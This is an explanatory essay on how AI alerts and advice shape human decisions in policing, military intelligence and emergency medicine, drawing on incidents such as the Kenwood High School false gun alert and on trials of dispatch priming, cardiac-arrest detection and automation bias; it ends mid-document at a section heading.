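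*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other when commanders received it.

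The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely. They discovered that the conclusion had come from a chatbot and was wrong, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

The officials' reason for looking again is not public. They may have done so because boarding a Chinese ship is unusual and obviously dangerous, whereas the school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day. If so, they might have accepted the same report about a less sensitive ship. The check was a simple comparison of the claim with the evidence behind it, but it came very late.

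Using AI to format the report probably made the mistake harder to catch. A raw chatbot answer might have prompted a reader to ask for the source, while the standard format made it look as if an analyst had already weighed the evidence. A unit could counter this by marking every passage that AI wrote and attaching the question, the answer and the source documents. Before anyone orders aircraft to take off, a second analyst could also identify the cargo from the manifest without seeing the chatbot's answer.

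The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. But the sources described the failure in specific terms. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before.

Different parts of the US military use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for checking the systems' output, so it is hard to establish how many similar errors there have been. If each unit recorded the AI-written claims it checked and how many were false, including those someone caught in time, commanders would at least know how often such reports are wrong before acting on the next one.

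## Police alerts that bring officers with guns drawn

Police software reports a gun seen on camera, a burst of gunfire or a stolen car, but almost never recommends that an officer shoot. A dispatcher or colleague usually passes the report on, and the officers who arrive may have to judge a stranger's movements within seconds, with that report in mind.

### How a dispatcher's words change what officers do

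The best evidence comes from *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, a simulator experiment with 306 serving officers by the criminologist and former police officer Paul Taylor. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the design. The officers came from 18 agencies in two states and averaged 11 years on the job. Each stood with a laser pistol in front of a screen and heard a call about a possible trespasser, a man peering into the windows of a house. About 100 officers heard nothing more. The others also heard one of two updates, chosen at random, saying either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

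A video then showed the man facing the officer with a hand in his jacket pocket. For about half of the officers, he suddenly pulled out a phone and pointed it at them as if to film. For the rest, he pulled out a handgun. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a summary from Taylor's university, gives the results for the officers who saw the phone.

| What the officers had heard | Shot the man with the phone |
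|---|---|
| He appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% |
| Nothing about an object | 28% |
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |

Each row covers only about 50 officers, so the true size of the 34-point gap between the last two rows could be anywhere from about 16 to 52 points. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the gap.

When the man drew a gun, every officer shot him, whatever they had heard. Taylor informally observed that officers who expected a phone fired much later. On a real street, that delay could get an officer killed, so wrongly reporting a phone is dangerous too.

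The percentages apply to a man who suddenly points an object at an officer. Most people police meet don't do this, so 62% is not the chance that a wrong report of a gun will end in a shooting.

Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits one's first understanding and ignore the rest. But officers have reason to use the report, because a gun is more likely when someone has reported one. Whether the report helps depends on how often such reports are right.

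*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, by Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, reports an experiment in which officers saw photographs of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object, such as a wallet. They had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the photographs, officers received a message that the man was armed, which was correct 75% of the time. They shot 21.7% of the unarmed men after this message, compared with 13.3% without a message about a weapon. They failed to shoot 14.5% of the armed men after the message and 25.0% without it.

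The table applies these rates to 100 men whom a message describes as armed. The 9% is the share of correct alerts in the earlier school gun detector example.

| Share of messages that are right | Additional unarmed men shot | Armed men no longer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 8 |
| 9% | 8 | 1 |

The same message therefore protects officers when its source is reliable but mostly endangers innocent people when it isn't. The calculation assumes that officers react the same way to both sources, but officers who knew that most alerts were false might discount them. In this experiment, the absence of a message was also a hint, because only a quarter of the men who appeared without one were armed.

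Johnson and colleagues also used response times to model how people reached their decisions. In their model, the message made people lean away from shooting before the man appeared, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Once he appeared, the message made a harmless object count less strongly as a reason to hold fire. An officer may therefore arrive undecided and still mistake a phone for a gun.

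Few researchers have tried to repeat Taylor's result, and the findings are mixed. A virtual-reality experiment with 77 volunteers at a policing conference, about half of whom worked in law enforcement, found no significant effect of the dispatch message, but the sample was so small that the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020), a preliminary simulator study, found that the threat indicated by the dispatch message mattered more to the decision than the suspect's race.

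The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) cites research by Gillooly on real calls about mental health or public assaults. Officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to class such a call as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so.

The adviser in Taylor's experiment was a human dispatcher. The result applies most directly to AI when a dispatcher relays an alert to officers, because they may not know it came from software. It is less clear how officers respond when they do know. They might discount a camera alert or trust it more than a frightened caller. A dispatcher can ask a caller how close they were and why they thought the object was a gun, but can't ask a gun detector those questions.

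### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The Kenwood alert had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" by the time officers arrived. Four students sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their account, in which at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When the officers found nothing, one said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

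These are allegations, although *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) includes body-camera images of police confronting the group. The remark about running, if accurate, is alarming because a frightened teenager might well run from eight officers, and officers expecting a gun could take this as confirmation that he had one.

Two groups of human reviewers had looked at the image and disagreed. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner that the company's monitoring staff verified it as a likely gun and forwarded it to the district within seconds. The district's safety staff and a police representative then cancelled the alert. The spokesperson said the object still looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it wasn't one. Taki Allen, the student who had been holding the bag, also saw the image and said it looked like a bag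 of chips.

According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90% (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Maryland's education inspector general found that the position and movement of the student's hand and the object's reflective surface had helped to trigger the alert. A reviewer who opens such an image already knows that the software has flagged a gun, so the first human check wasn't independent of the software. One remedy would be to mix flagged images with ordinary ones and ask reviewers what each person is holding.

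The inspector general also traced how the principal missed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police department. One of the department's representatives helped cancel it 11 minutes before the principal reported it, so the precinct had time to call the right person, which could have stopped the response.

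Sending an alert to more people increases the chance that one of them will act on it after it is canceled. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of acting on a canceled alert, the chance that at least one does so is 14% with 15 recipients and 5% with five. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to security staff. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that principals are not security experts and that the district had had no false positives. He also described contacting parents about children with toy weapons, so he may not count a toy as a false positive. If so, his claim is better evidence of how staff handled alerts than of how often the software found real guns.

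When an alert is cancelled, a safer design would replace the image with the word "cancelled" on every phone, disable the original link and automatically notify the police dispatcher. Sending alerts to fewer people or providing more training would not guarantee that the next person sees a cancellation. The dispatcher should also call one designated safety desk before sending officers to a gun alert, unless there is other evidence of an attack.

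The police said their officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". This may be a fair defence of individual officers who heard only that someone had a weapon, but it doesn't justify a procedure that gave them this information after a colleague had helped establish that it was wrong.

### What school gun detectors find and miss

These alerts rarely need police, according to the inspector general's figures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the Baltimore County schools over two years required police notification. As a rough estimate, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would need the police.

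The lawsuit treats the remaining 99% as false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The software can be working correctly when it flags a replica pistol, even though a replica is a poor reason to send armed officers. The district should count real guns, replicas and harmless objects separately.

These figures don't count guns that the software missed. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, but it gave no alert before the shooting. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, Omnilert has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. The company had marketed the software as able to detect guns before a shot is fired, but it can do so only if a camera has a clear enough view of the gun.

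Gun detectors do sometimes find real weapons. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's AI system identified six firearms. A Baltimore County councilman said that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. An early warning could save lives, but neither account shows how much sooner anyone acted because of the alerts or what would have happened without them.

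The inspector general concluded that Omnilert had not shown bias at Kenwood, because the software doesn't consider a person's race or gender. This is weak evidence, since software can make more mistakes about some groups even when race isn't an input. Allen is Black, and his grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students. Comparing false alerts, and how staff responded to them, by race would address both concerns.

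### Gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector, uses microphones on buildings and street lights. Software locates loud noises and assesses whether they are gunfire, and reviewers at SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, check the recordings before police receive an alert.

City audits have found that most alerts lead to no evidence of a shooting. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. New York City's comptroller (2024) found that police confirmed shootings in 13% of the 940 alerts in June 2023.

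SoundThinking replies, correctly, that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. A shooter can leave before police arrive, and someone can pick up the cartridge cases. The company advertises 97% accuracy, but that figure relies on police reporting the system's mistakes. Officers who find nothing usually can't tell whether there was a shooting, so they may not report a mistake. The true share of correct alerts is probably between the two figures.

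For an officer on the way to an alert, the audits are more useful than the advertised accuracy because they show that police find no evidence of a gun crime about nine times in ten. Even a correct alert doesn't identify who fired, and the people still outside may be neighbours or victims.

According to a lawsuit described by ArcaMax, Chicago trained officers responding to ShotSpotter alerts to approach without drawing their weapons, ask people questions and leave if they found no evidence of gunfire. On April 13, 2024, ShotSpotter reported two shots next door to a house where about two dozen Black people were celebrating a birthday. Officers arrived about ten minutes later and watched the house for another ten. The lawsuit says two of them then approached with their guns drawn, despite their training and the time they had had to look, and one pointed his gun at the group.

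Fast alerts can help victims by bringing police to shootings that nobody reports. Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) found that ShotSpotter alerts in Camden, New Jersey, were associated with gunshot victims reaching hospital sooner. This is a benefit, but it doesn't by itself show that more victims survived.

Officers must also be free to respond to a quick alert. In May 2023, ShotSpotter correctly detected more than half a dozen shots in Chicago, but police were busy and took over half an hour to arrive, according to the Chicago Tribune's *With ShotSpotter staying in Chicago for the time being, dispute continues* (2024). They found Areanah Preston, an off-duty police officer, fatally shot outside her home. Sending cars to hundreds of alerts with no confirmed shooting may leave fewer available for calls like this one. The City of Chicago (2024) announced that it would stop using ShotSpotter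 in September 2024.

### Number plates and faces

Automatic number-plate readers compare the plates of passing cars with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. In San Francisco in 2009, a reader misread one digit on Denise Green's plate. Police held Green at gunpoint and handcuffed her, although she was driving a dark red Lexus and the plate on the list belonged to a grey truck. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers drew their guns on Brittney Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six. Gilliam's car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana.

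A test of how accurately a camera reads characters would not reveal the Aurora mistake, because the camera read the number correctly. Officers could have caught both errors by comparing the vehicle's state and type with the record before the stop. Such checks matter because false matches can be common. Jason Potts of the Vallejo, California, police reported in 2018 that 37% of the matches from the city's fixed readers were misreads.

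Officers often act on a face-recognition match only after it has led to an arrest warrant. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a shop theft he had not committed. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera with an old photograph of him. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams from a set of photographs. That identification relied on the same video as the software, although it looked like confirmation from a witness.

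Live face recognition leaves less time for such checks, though London officers still make one before acting on a match. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private camera network in New Orleans had sent face-recognition alerts directly to officers' phones until police paused them that April.

Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on body cameras in December 2025, with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Officers on the street received no alerts, and staff reviewed the matches later, which is a good way to measure errors before they can hurt anyone. Some people on the list had labels such as "armed and dangerous", so in live use a false match could attach that warning to a harmless stranger a few metres from the officer.

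AI that transcribes or translates emergency calls could create the same expectation. If it turned "he doesn't have a gun" into "he does have a gun", the responding officers would be wrongly told of a gun, as some were in Taylor's experiment. Little public evidence exists on how often such errors occur or whether they have led officers to use force. A dispatcher can guard against them by replaying the recording whenever a transcript mentions a weapon.

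### Has an AI alert led to a police shooting?

At least one police officer has opened fire after what was probably a false alert. On January 25, 2024, three Chicago officers were responding to a ShotSpotter alert when they saw a boy standing near a house. COPA (2024), the city's police oversight agency, reported that one of them heard a loud bang while getting out of the car and fired towards the boy. The bang was a firework, and the shot missed. Fireworks probably set off the alert too, according to the Chicago Tribune.

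The alert brought the officers there and gave them a reason to expect gunfire. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* describes video of the boy lighting fireworks as police approached and an officer yelling "shots fired". An officer on an ordinary patrol might also have mistaken a sudden bang for a shot. In its preliminary account, COPA did not assess how much the alert had contributed.

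A disastrous shooting can also follow a correct alert. In March 2021, ShotSpotter detected real gunfire in Chicago, and a responding officer chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo and shot him dead. Video shows that the boy had let go of a gun less than a second before the shot and was raising his empty hands. Better detection would not have prevented his death, because the alert was correct.

These cases don't establish that an AI alert has caused a police shooting that would not otherwise have happened. There is too little evidence to estimate how often alerts contribute to shootings, and the small number of known cases is only slightly reassuring because police records may not show that a call began with a software alert. The officers at Kenwood were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", so if one of them had fired, a search of shooting reports for "AI" or "Omnilert" might have found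 nothing.

The first police account of a shooting can also be wrong. Hochhauser, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that Chicago police initially said they had fired at a man who had shot at them. Departments should record the original source of every weapon report and the exact words officers heard, so that investigators can look for a pattern.

### What a dispatcher should say

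Dispatchers can't solve the problem by withholding reports of weapons. Taylor considers it unrealistic to expect that of them, and it could endanger officers or bystanders. After police in Boise, Idaho, shot a corrections officer they had mistaken for a suspect, official reviews found that dispatchers had not passed on everything they knew, according to Police1. The wounded officer disputes this in a complaint.

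The alert "person with a gun" omits what a person or system detected, where the report came from and whether anyone has checked it. A better rule is to include this information and leave out conclusions that nobody has established.

| Situation | What the dispatcher could say | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked a camera alert | "Unconfirmed camera alert. Dark object in a person's hand. Staff are checking the image. No caller and no shots reported." | "Person with a gun" |
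| A trained reviewer sees a gun | "A reviewer sees what looks like a handgun in the right hand. No other source so far." | "Confirmed gunman" |
| A gunshot detector sounds | "Sensor reports two loud bangs, possibly fireworks. No caller and no description of a shooter." | "Shots fired by a suspect" |
| A plate reader finds a match | "Unverified plate match. Check the state, make and colour before stopping the car." | "Stolen car, occupants may be armed" |
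| Reviewers cancel an alert | "Camera alert cancelled at 7:06. Reviewers saw no weapon. Stop responding and confirm." | The original description of a weapon |

The last row requires a reply because an officer already driving to the scene may miss a message. If other evidence suggests an attack, the dispatcher should report that evidence separately instead of repeating the cancelled alert. The dispatcher should also say when two reports come from the same source, as the camera alert and the principal's report did at Kenwood.

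Cautious wording in an alert may not be enough to make officers wait. In Taylor's study, the dispatcher said only that the man "appeared to be holding a gun", and 62% of the officers still shot him when he produced a phone. Alerts might work better if they included the source and the fact that there was no witness, but officers could hear "unconfirmed" so often that they stop noticing it.

Police could test the wording in the same kind of simulator before using it on the street. One group of officers would hear "person with a gun", another "unconfirmed camera alert", and a third the fuller version in the table. The test would need about 130 officers per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in mistaken shootings from 62% to 45%. It would need about another 130 per wording to face a man who draws a real gun. Researchers should time those officers' responses, because wording that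 makes officers less likely to shoot someone holding a phone might also slow them down when they are in danger.

Changes to an alert's wording work best alongside tactics that give officers more time, which are Taylor's main recommendation. Officers responding to an unconfirmed alert can stop at a distance, take cover and watch the person's hands before approaching. At Kenwood, officers who did this might have seen four boys eating chips at a picnic table.

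## Paramedics and dispatchers: advice on whom to treat first

A paramedic who treats one casualty first may leave another to die. Like a decision to shoot, this choice is fast, uncertain and often irreversible. Holbrook has suggested that the drone experiments could apply to it, according to UC Merced. Unlike a wrongful shot, though, a fatal triage error is usually a failure to give care. Waiting for more information is also risky, because patients can get worse in the meantime.

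Undertriage, or giving a patient too low a priority, delays treatment that could save a life. Overtriage, or giving a patient too high a priority, ties up ambulances and surgeons that someone else may need. The American College of Surgeons recommends at most 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage for major injuries, according to the *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool*. The same study notes that economic evaluations have consistently found such cautious targets not to be cost-effective.

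### How responders sort casualties

The usual triage schemes for major incidents first put everyone who can walk into priority 3, as *Triage in major incidents* explains. Measurements such as breathing and heart rate then separate priority 1 patients, who need life-saving treatment immediately, from priority 2 patients.

Measuring takes time that a bleeding casualty may not have. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster British scheme that relies on what a responder can see and hear, such as whether someone is walking, talking or breathing. Teams of ten police officers, firefighters or ambulance staff sorted 37 simulated casualties in five to eight minutes, while an ambulance team using the older tool took 25 minutes. Both schemes put about 80% of casualties in the right category. The faster one gave 6.2% too low a priority and 13.1% too high a priority.

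The reported time was about ten seconds per casualty, but ten people were working at once, so each casualty took closer to 100 seconds of one person's time, including any treatment. Any advice from software would have to fit within that time. Ambulance staff can then repeat the assessment with the slower tool and correct the casualty's initial category.

AI could change a patient's category at any of these stages. A dispatcher might upgrade a call after an alert. At the scene, software might flag a chest wound in someone who can still walk and move them from priority 3 to priority 1. Park and colleagues cite an analysis of the Paris attacks, according to which people with penetrating wounds to the trunk typically got too low a priority. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a casualty assessment system whose developers want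 it to remain a support for expert responders. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that newer hospital systems promise to reorder an emergency room's queue with little human input.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The best-known trial of AI advice to dispatchers found that they made little use of it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the software recalculated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded it without showing it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a doctor.

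The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were about a confirmed cardiac arrest. It found more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, but raised many more false alarms.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left unflagged | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the alert typically appeared some 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

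Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and write that they themselves should have given the dispatchers more training. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave no reasons for its alerts. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the 54 flagged arrests they missed.

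The trial had little chance of showing a benefit, however. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 percentage points. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

The dispatchers' doubts were also understandable. Acting on every alert would have meant about 1,519 extra emergency responses, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Alerts that would have led to an extra response were therefore right only about 3% of the time. By the formula used earlier for deadly force, following such an alert is worthwhile only if missing a cardiac arrest is at least 28 times as bad as sending a crew needlessly. That judgement is reasonable when crews are free, since the extra responses would have increased emergency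 dispatches by only 2.7%, and it implies that the dispatchers used the advice too little.

The researchers left false alerts out of the main comparison, so it can't show whether they distracted dispatchers or delayed help for other callers.

### Why Swedish dispatchers followed the software

Dispatchers in the later Swedish trial used the advice much more. Spangler and colleagues found that they sent the first ambulance to the patient the software chose in 80.9% of cases when they could see its advice, compared with 54.0% when it was hidden. The researchers estimate that if dispatchers had always followed the software, the sickest patient would have got the first ambulance 72.2% of the time, instead of 68.3%. In the fifth of cases in which dispatchers overrode the software, their choice was therefore right about 20 percentage points less often than the software's would have been.

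The coloured confidence marks didn't help dispatchers decide when to override the software. It was right in 78.5% of the cases it marked red and 67.4% of those it marked orange, but they followed it about equally often in both.

The way the advice reached the dispatchers may explain the difference from Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers asked for it when they had to choose a patient. Following it required no extra ambulance, whereas acting on a Copenhagen alert required a doctor and a crew. Some Swedish dispatchers may even have repeated comparisons in which the trial hid the advice, hoping to see it.

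### Giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose

Neither trial planted errors in the advice, but several simulations have done so, with very different results.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, emergency care providers assessed cases of injured children who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had 30 seconds to finish answering after each case description ended. Each provider was due to receive 12 recommendations, three of which were wrong. Participants saw a wrong recommendation 71 times but switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice. Most had already made up their minds before the advice appeared.

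This also casts doubt on the benefit of the recommendations. Among answers chosen while the case was still being described, before any recommendation appeared, 64% were right in the recommendation condition and 56% were right without AI. That part of the gain must be due to the on-screen summary or chance.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose drug doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw an AI recommendation for each. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous ones, or 92% counting the times they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. If only one recommendation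 in 20 were dangerous and doctors behaved the same way, about seven in eight of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping some of those could still be sensible, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

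The type of error probably explains much of the contrast. The dangerous doses in Festor's study were extreme and the doctors were not under time pressure, whereas a slightly wrong category for an ambiguous mammogram looks plausible. Labelling a civilian vehicle as a launcher is more like the mammogram error, because an obviously wrong target would probably not have reached the analyst.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning when the suggestions had no planted errors, and 73.3%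 when the suggestions for three of the six cases had one. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

A warning about the specific case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice with similar planted errors. Those who also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on ratings from three different language models, reasoned significantly better. The colours in the Swedish study had less effect, perhaps partly because they came from the same software as the advice.

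Clinicians accept harmful advice in real work too. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The model's advice was harmful in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 59% of those, or about one in 22 of all encounters. A follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

### Choosing who gets intensive care

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) report the medical experiment closest to a decision about who lives. They gave 32 doctors in Vienna the records of 59 real patients and asked them to choose between intensive care and palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure. The doctors estimated each patient's chance of survival, saw an estimate they believed came from AI, and estimated again.

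They typically moved a third of the way towards the software's figure, although they rated their trust in it at only 4 out of 10. The typical change was only four percentage points, but in the researchers' model of admissions, a rise of that size would lift a borderline patient's chance of intensive care from 50% to about 64%, and an equal fall would lower it to about 36%.

For some patients, the display included a chart that supposedly showed the factors behind the estimate, though some of the factors were fictional and the values were random. The chart made no significant difference to how much the estimate influenced doctors, but those who could remember both versions later rated their trust at 7 with the chart and 4 without it. Doctors' statements about how much they trust a system are therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them, and the same may be true of officers who insist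 that they ignore the machine.

### How often language models get triage wrong

Published error rates depend heavily on the cases chosen. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. The tool undertriaged 52% of emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and overtriaged 65% of non-urgent cases.

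The 52% comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes, the tool never undertriaged. The two sets together give a rate of 17%. The test also forced the tool to choose one of four letters, and *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found cases in which a model picked the wrong letter but gave sound advice in its own words.

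Other tests produced lower rates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots undertriaged 5.5% of emergencies, and that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies overtriaged more. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found undertriage of 2% to 17% and overtriage of 8% to 29%.

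Human triage is also unreliable. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage category as doctors for 53% of children, while ChatGPT 4o did so for 76% and Grok 3 for 47%.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested language models at five points during a conversation between a nurse and a patient, and found that evidence beyond the patient's opening complaint did not improve the models' triage. If a model's first assessment is wrong, it may therefore repeat the mistake when asked again later.

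### Matching a machine to a trusted medic

Some triage choices have no correct answer, and experienced leaders may disagree about them. Two soldiers may have equally serious wounds, or a medic may have to choose between treating one casualty and searching for more. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to build software that makes such decisions as a trusted human would (DARPA, 2022). *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the trust the programme seeks as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

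Researchers give medics scenarios and score their priorities from the answers. One score measures how much a medic favours patients who weren't to blame for the situation, and another how much they favour their own unit. Others cover the medic's own safety and the choice between searching and staying. The researchers then give a language model similar or opposing priorities, show the medic its decisions, and ask whether the medic would trust the model.

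McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 US military medical personnel. Sharing an AI system's priorities only weakly predicted trust in it, with a correlation of about 0.22 (roughly 5% of the variation). But when participants had to choose between a system that matched their priorities and one that didn't, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, they learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI, so their answers may not show whether they would knowingly delegate to one.

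Software that matches a person's priorities doesn't necessarily make the right decisions. *ALIGN* (2025) describes an injured thief and a less seriously injured person who had tried to stop the theft. An ordinary language model chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. After researchers set it to value moral merit, it chose the other person. On a battlefield, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so a medic who treated a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded prisoner would break it. Software that copied that medic would repeat the violation whenever it faced the same choice.

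An adviser matched to its user's priorities is also less useful as a check, because its advice rarely conflicts with them. In targeting, a system set to a commander's tolerance for civilian deaths would tend to approve the strikes the commander already favoured. DARPA's results show that people prefer matched advisers, which makes such systems easier to sell but is also a reason for caution.

### Which lessons apply to deadly force

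The Copenhagen remedy of training people to follow alerts more often does not apply to decisions to shoot. An alert that is right 3% of the time when it contradicts the dispatcher may justify sending an ambulance. But if a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a missed threat, as in the earlier example, shooting is justified only when the probability that the threat is real is at least 90%.

Medical results apply better to the steps before force than to the use of force. A shot cannot be reassessed, unlike a triage category, which can change at the second assessment if the patient is still alive. Moving a drone to look at a vehicle again resembles sending an ambulance, because it takes few resources and someone can reassess the situation when it arrives. Sending armed officers is different because their arrival can endanger an innocent person, as it did at Kenwood High School.

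Patients also rarely try to deceive a triage system, whereas fighters have good reason to deceive targeting software. Error rates measured in hospitals may therefore underestimate error rates in war, even when the software and the people using it are equally good.

Medicine's greatest advantage is that researchers can often find out what happened to the patients. Blomberg and colleagues could compare every alert with Denmark's national register of cardiac arrests, and the Swedish researchers had the vital signs that crews recorded on arrival. An army could copy the Copenhagen design by hiding its software's labels for a random half of targets and comparing analysts' decisions with and without them. To learn which decisions were right, it would also need to investigate who was at each target, including those it chose not to strike.

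## Who answers when the advice was wrong

When a false AI identification leads to a wrongful killing, several people may be at fault, each for a different decision. Under the law of war and in US police cases, relying on a machine doesn't automatically excuse any of them. But each can often show that they had some reason to trust the person who acted before them, so an inquiry may find serious failures without anyone being punished.

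Suppose image-recognition software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher. An analyst confirms the label, a commander approves the strike, and a drone crew fires, killing the driver. A database entry still described the site as a military depot, although the army had left years before.

| Who | What they decided | What could make their reliance unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crew | To fire | They saw people filling buckets from the tanker |
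| Analyst | To confirm the label | They never opened the image |
| Commander | To approve the strike, and how fast staff had to work | They knew that nobody was checking old records |
| Buyer | To put the software into use | They had no error rate from similar conditions |
| Data owner | To leave the entry unchanged | Someone had reported that the depot had closed |
| Maker | What to advertise and what to show on the screen | They knew the software confused tankers with launchers and didn't warn the army |

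In a police case, blame could fall on the officer who fires, the dispatcher, the chief, the city or school that bought the detector, and the detector's supplier, and blaming one of them doesn't clear the others.

### What an attacker has to check

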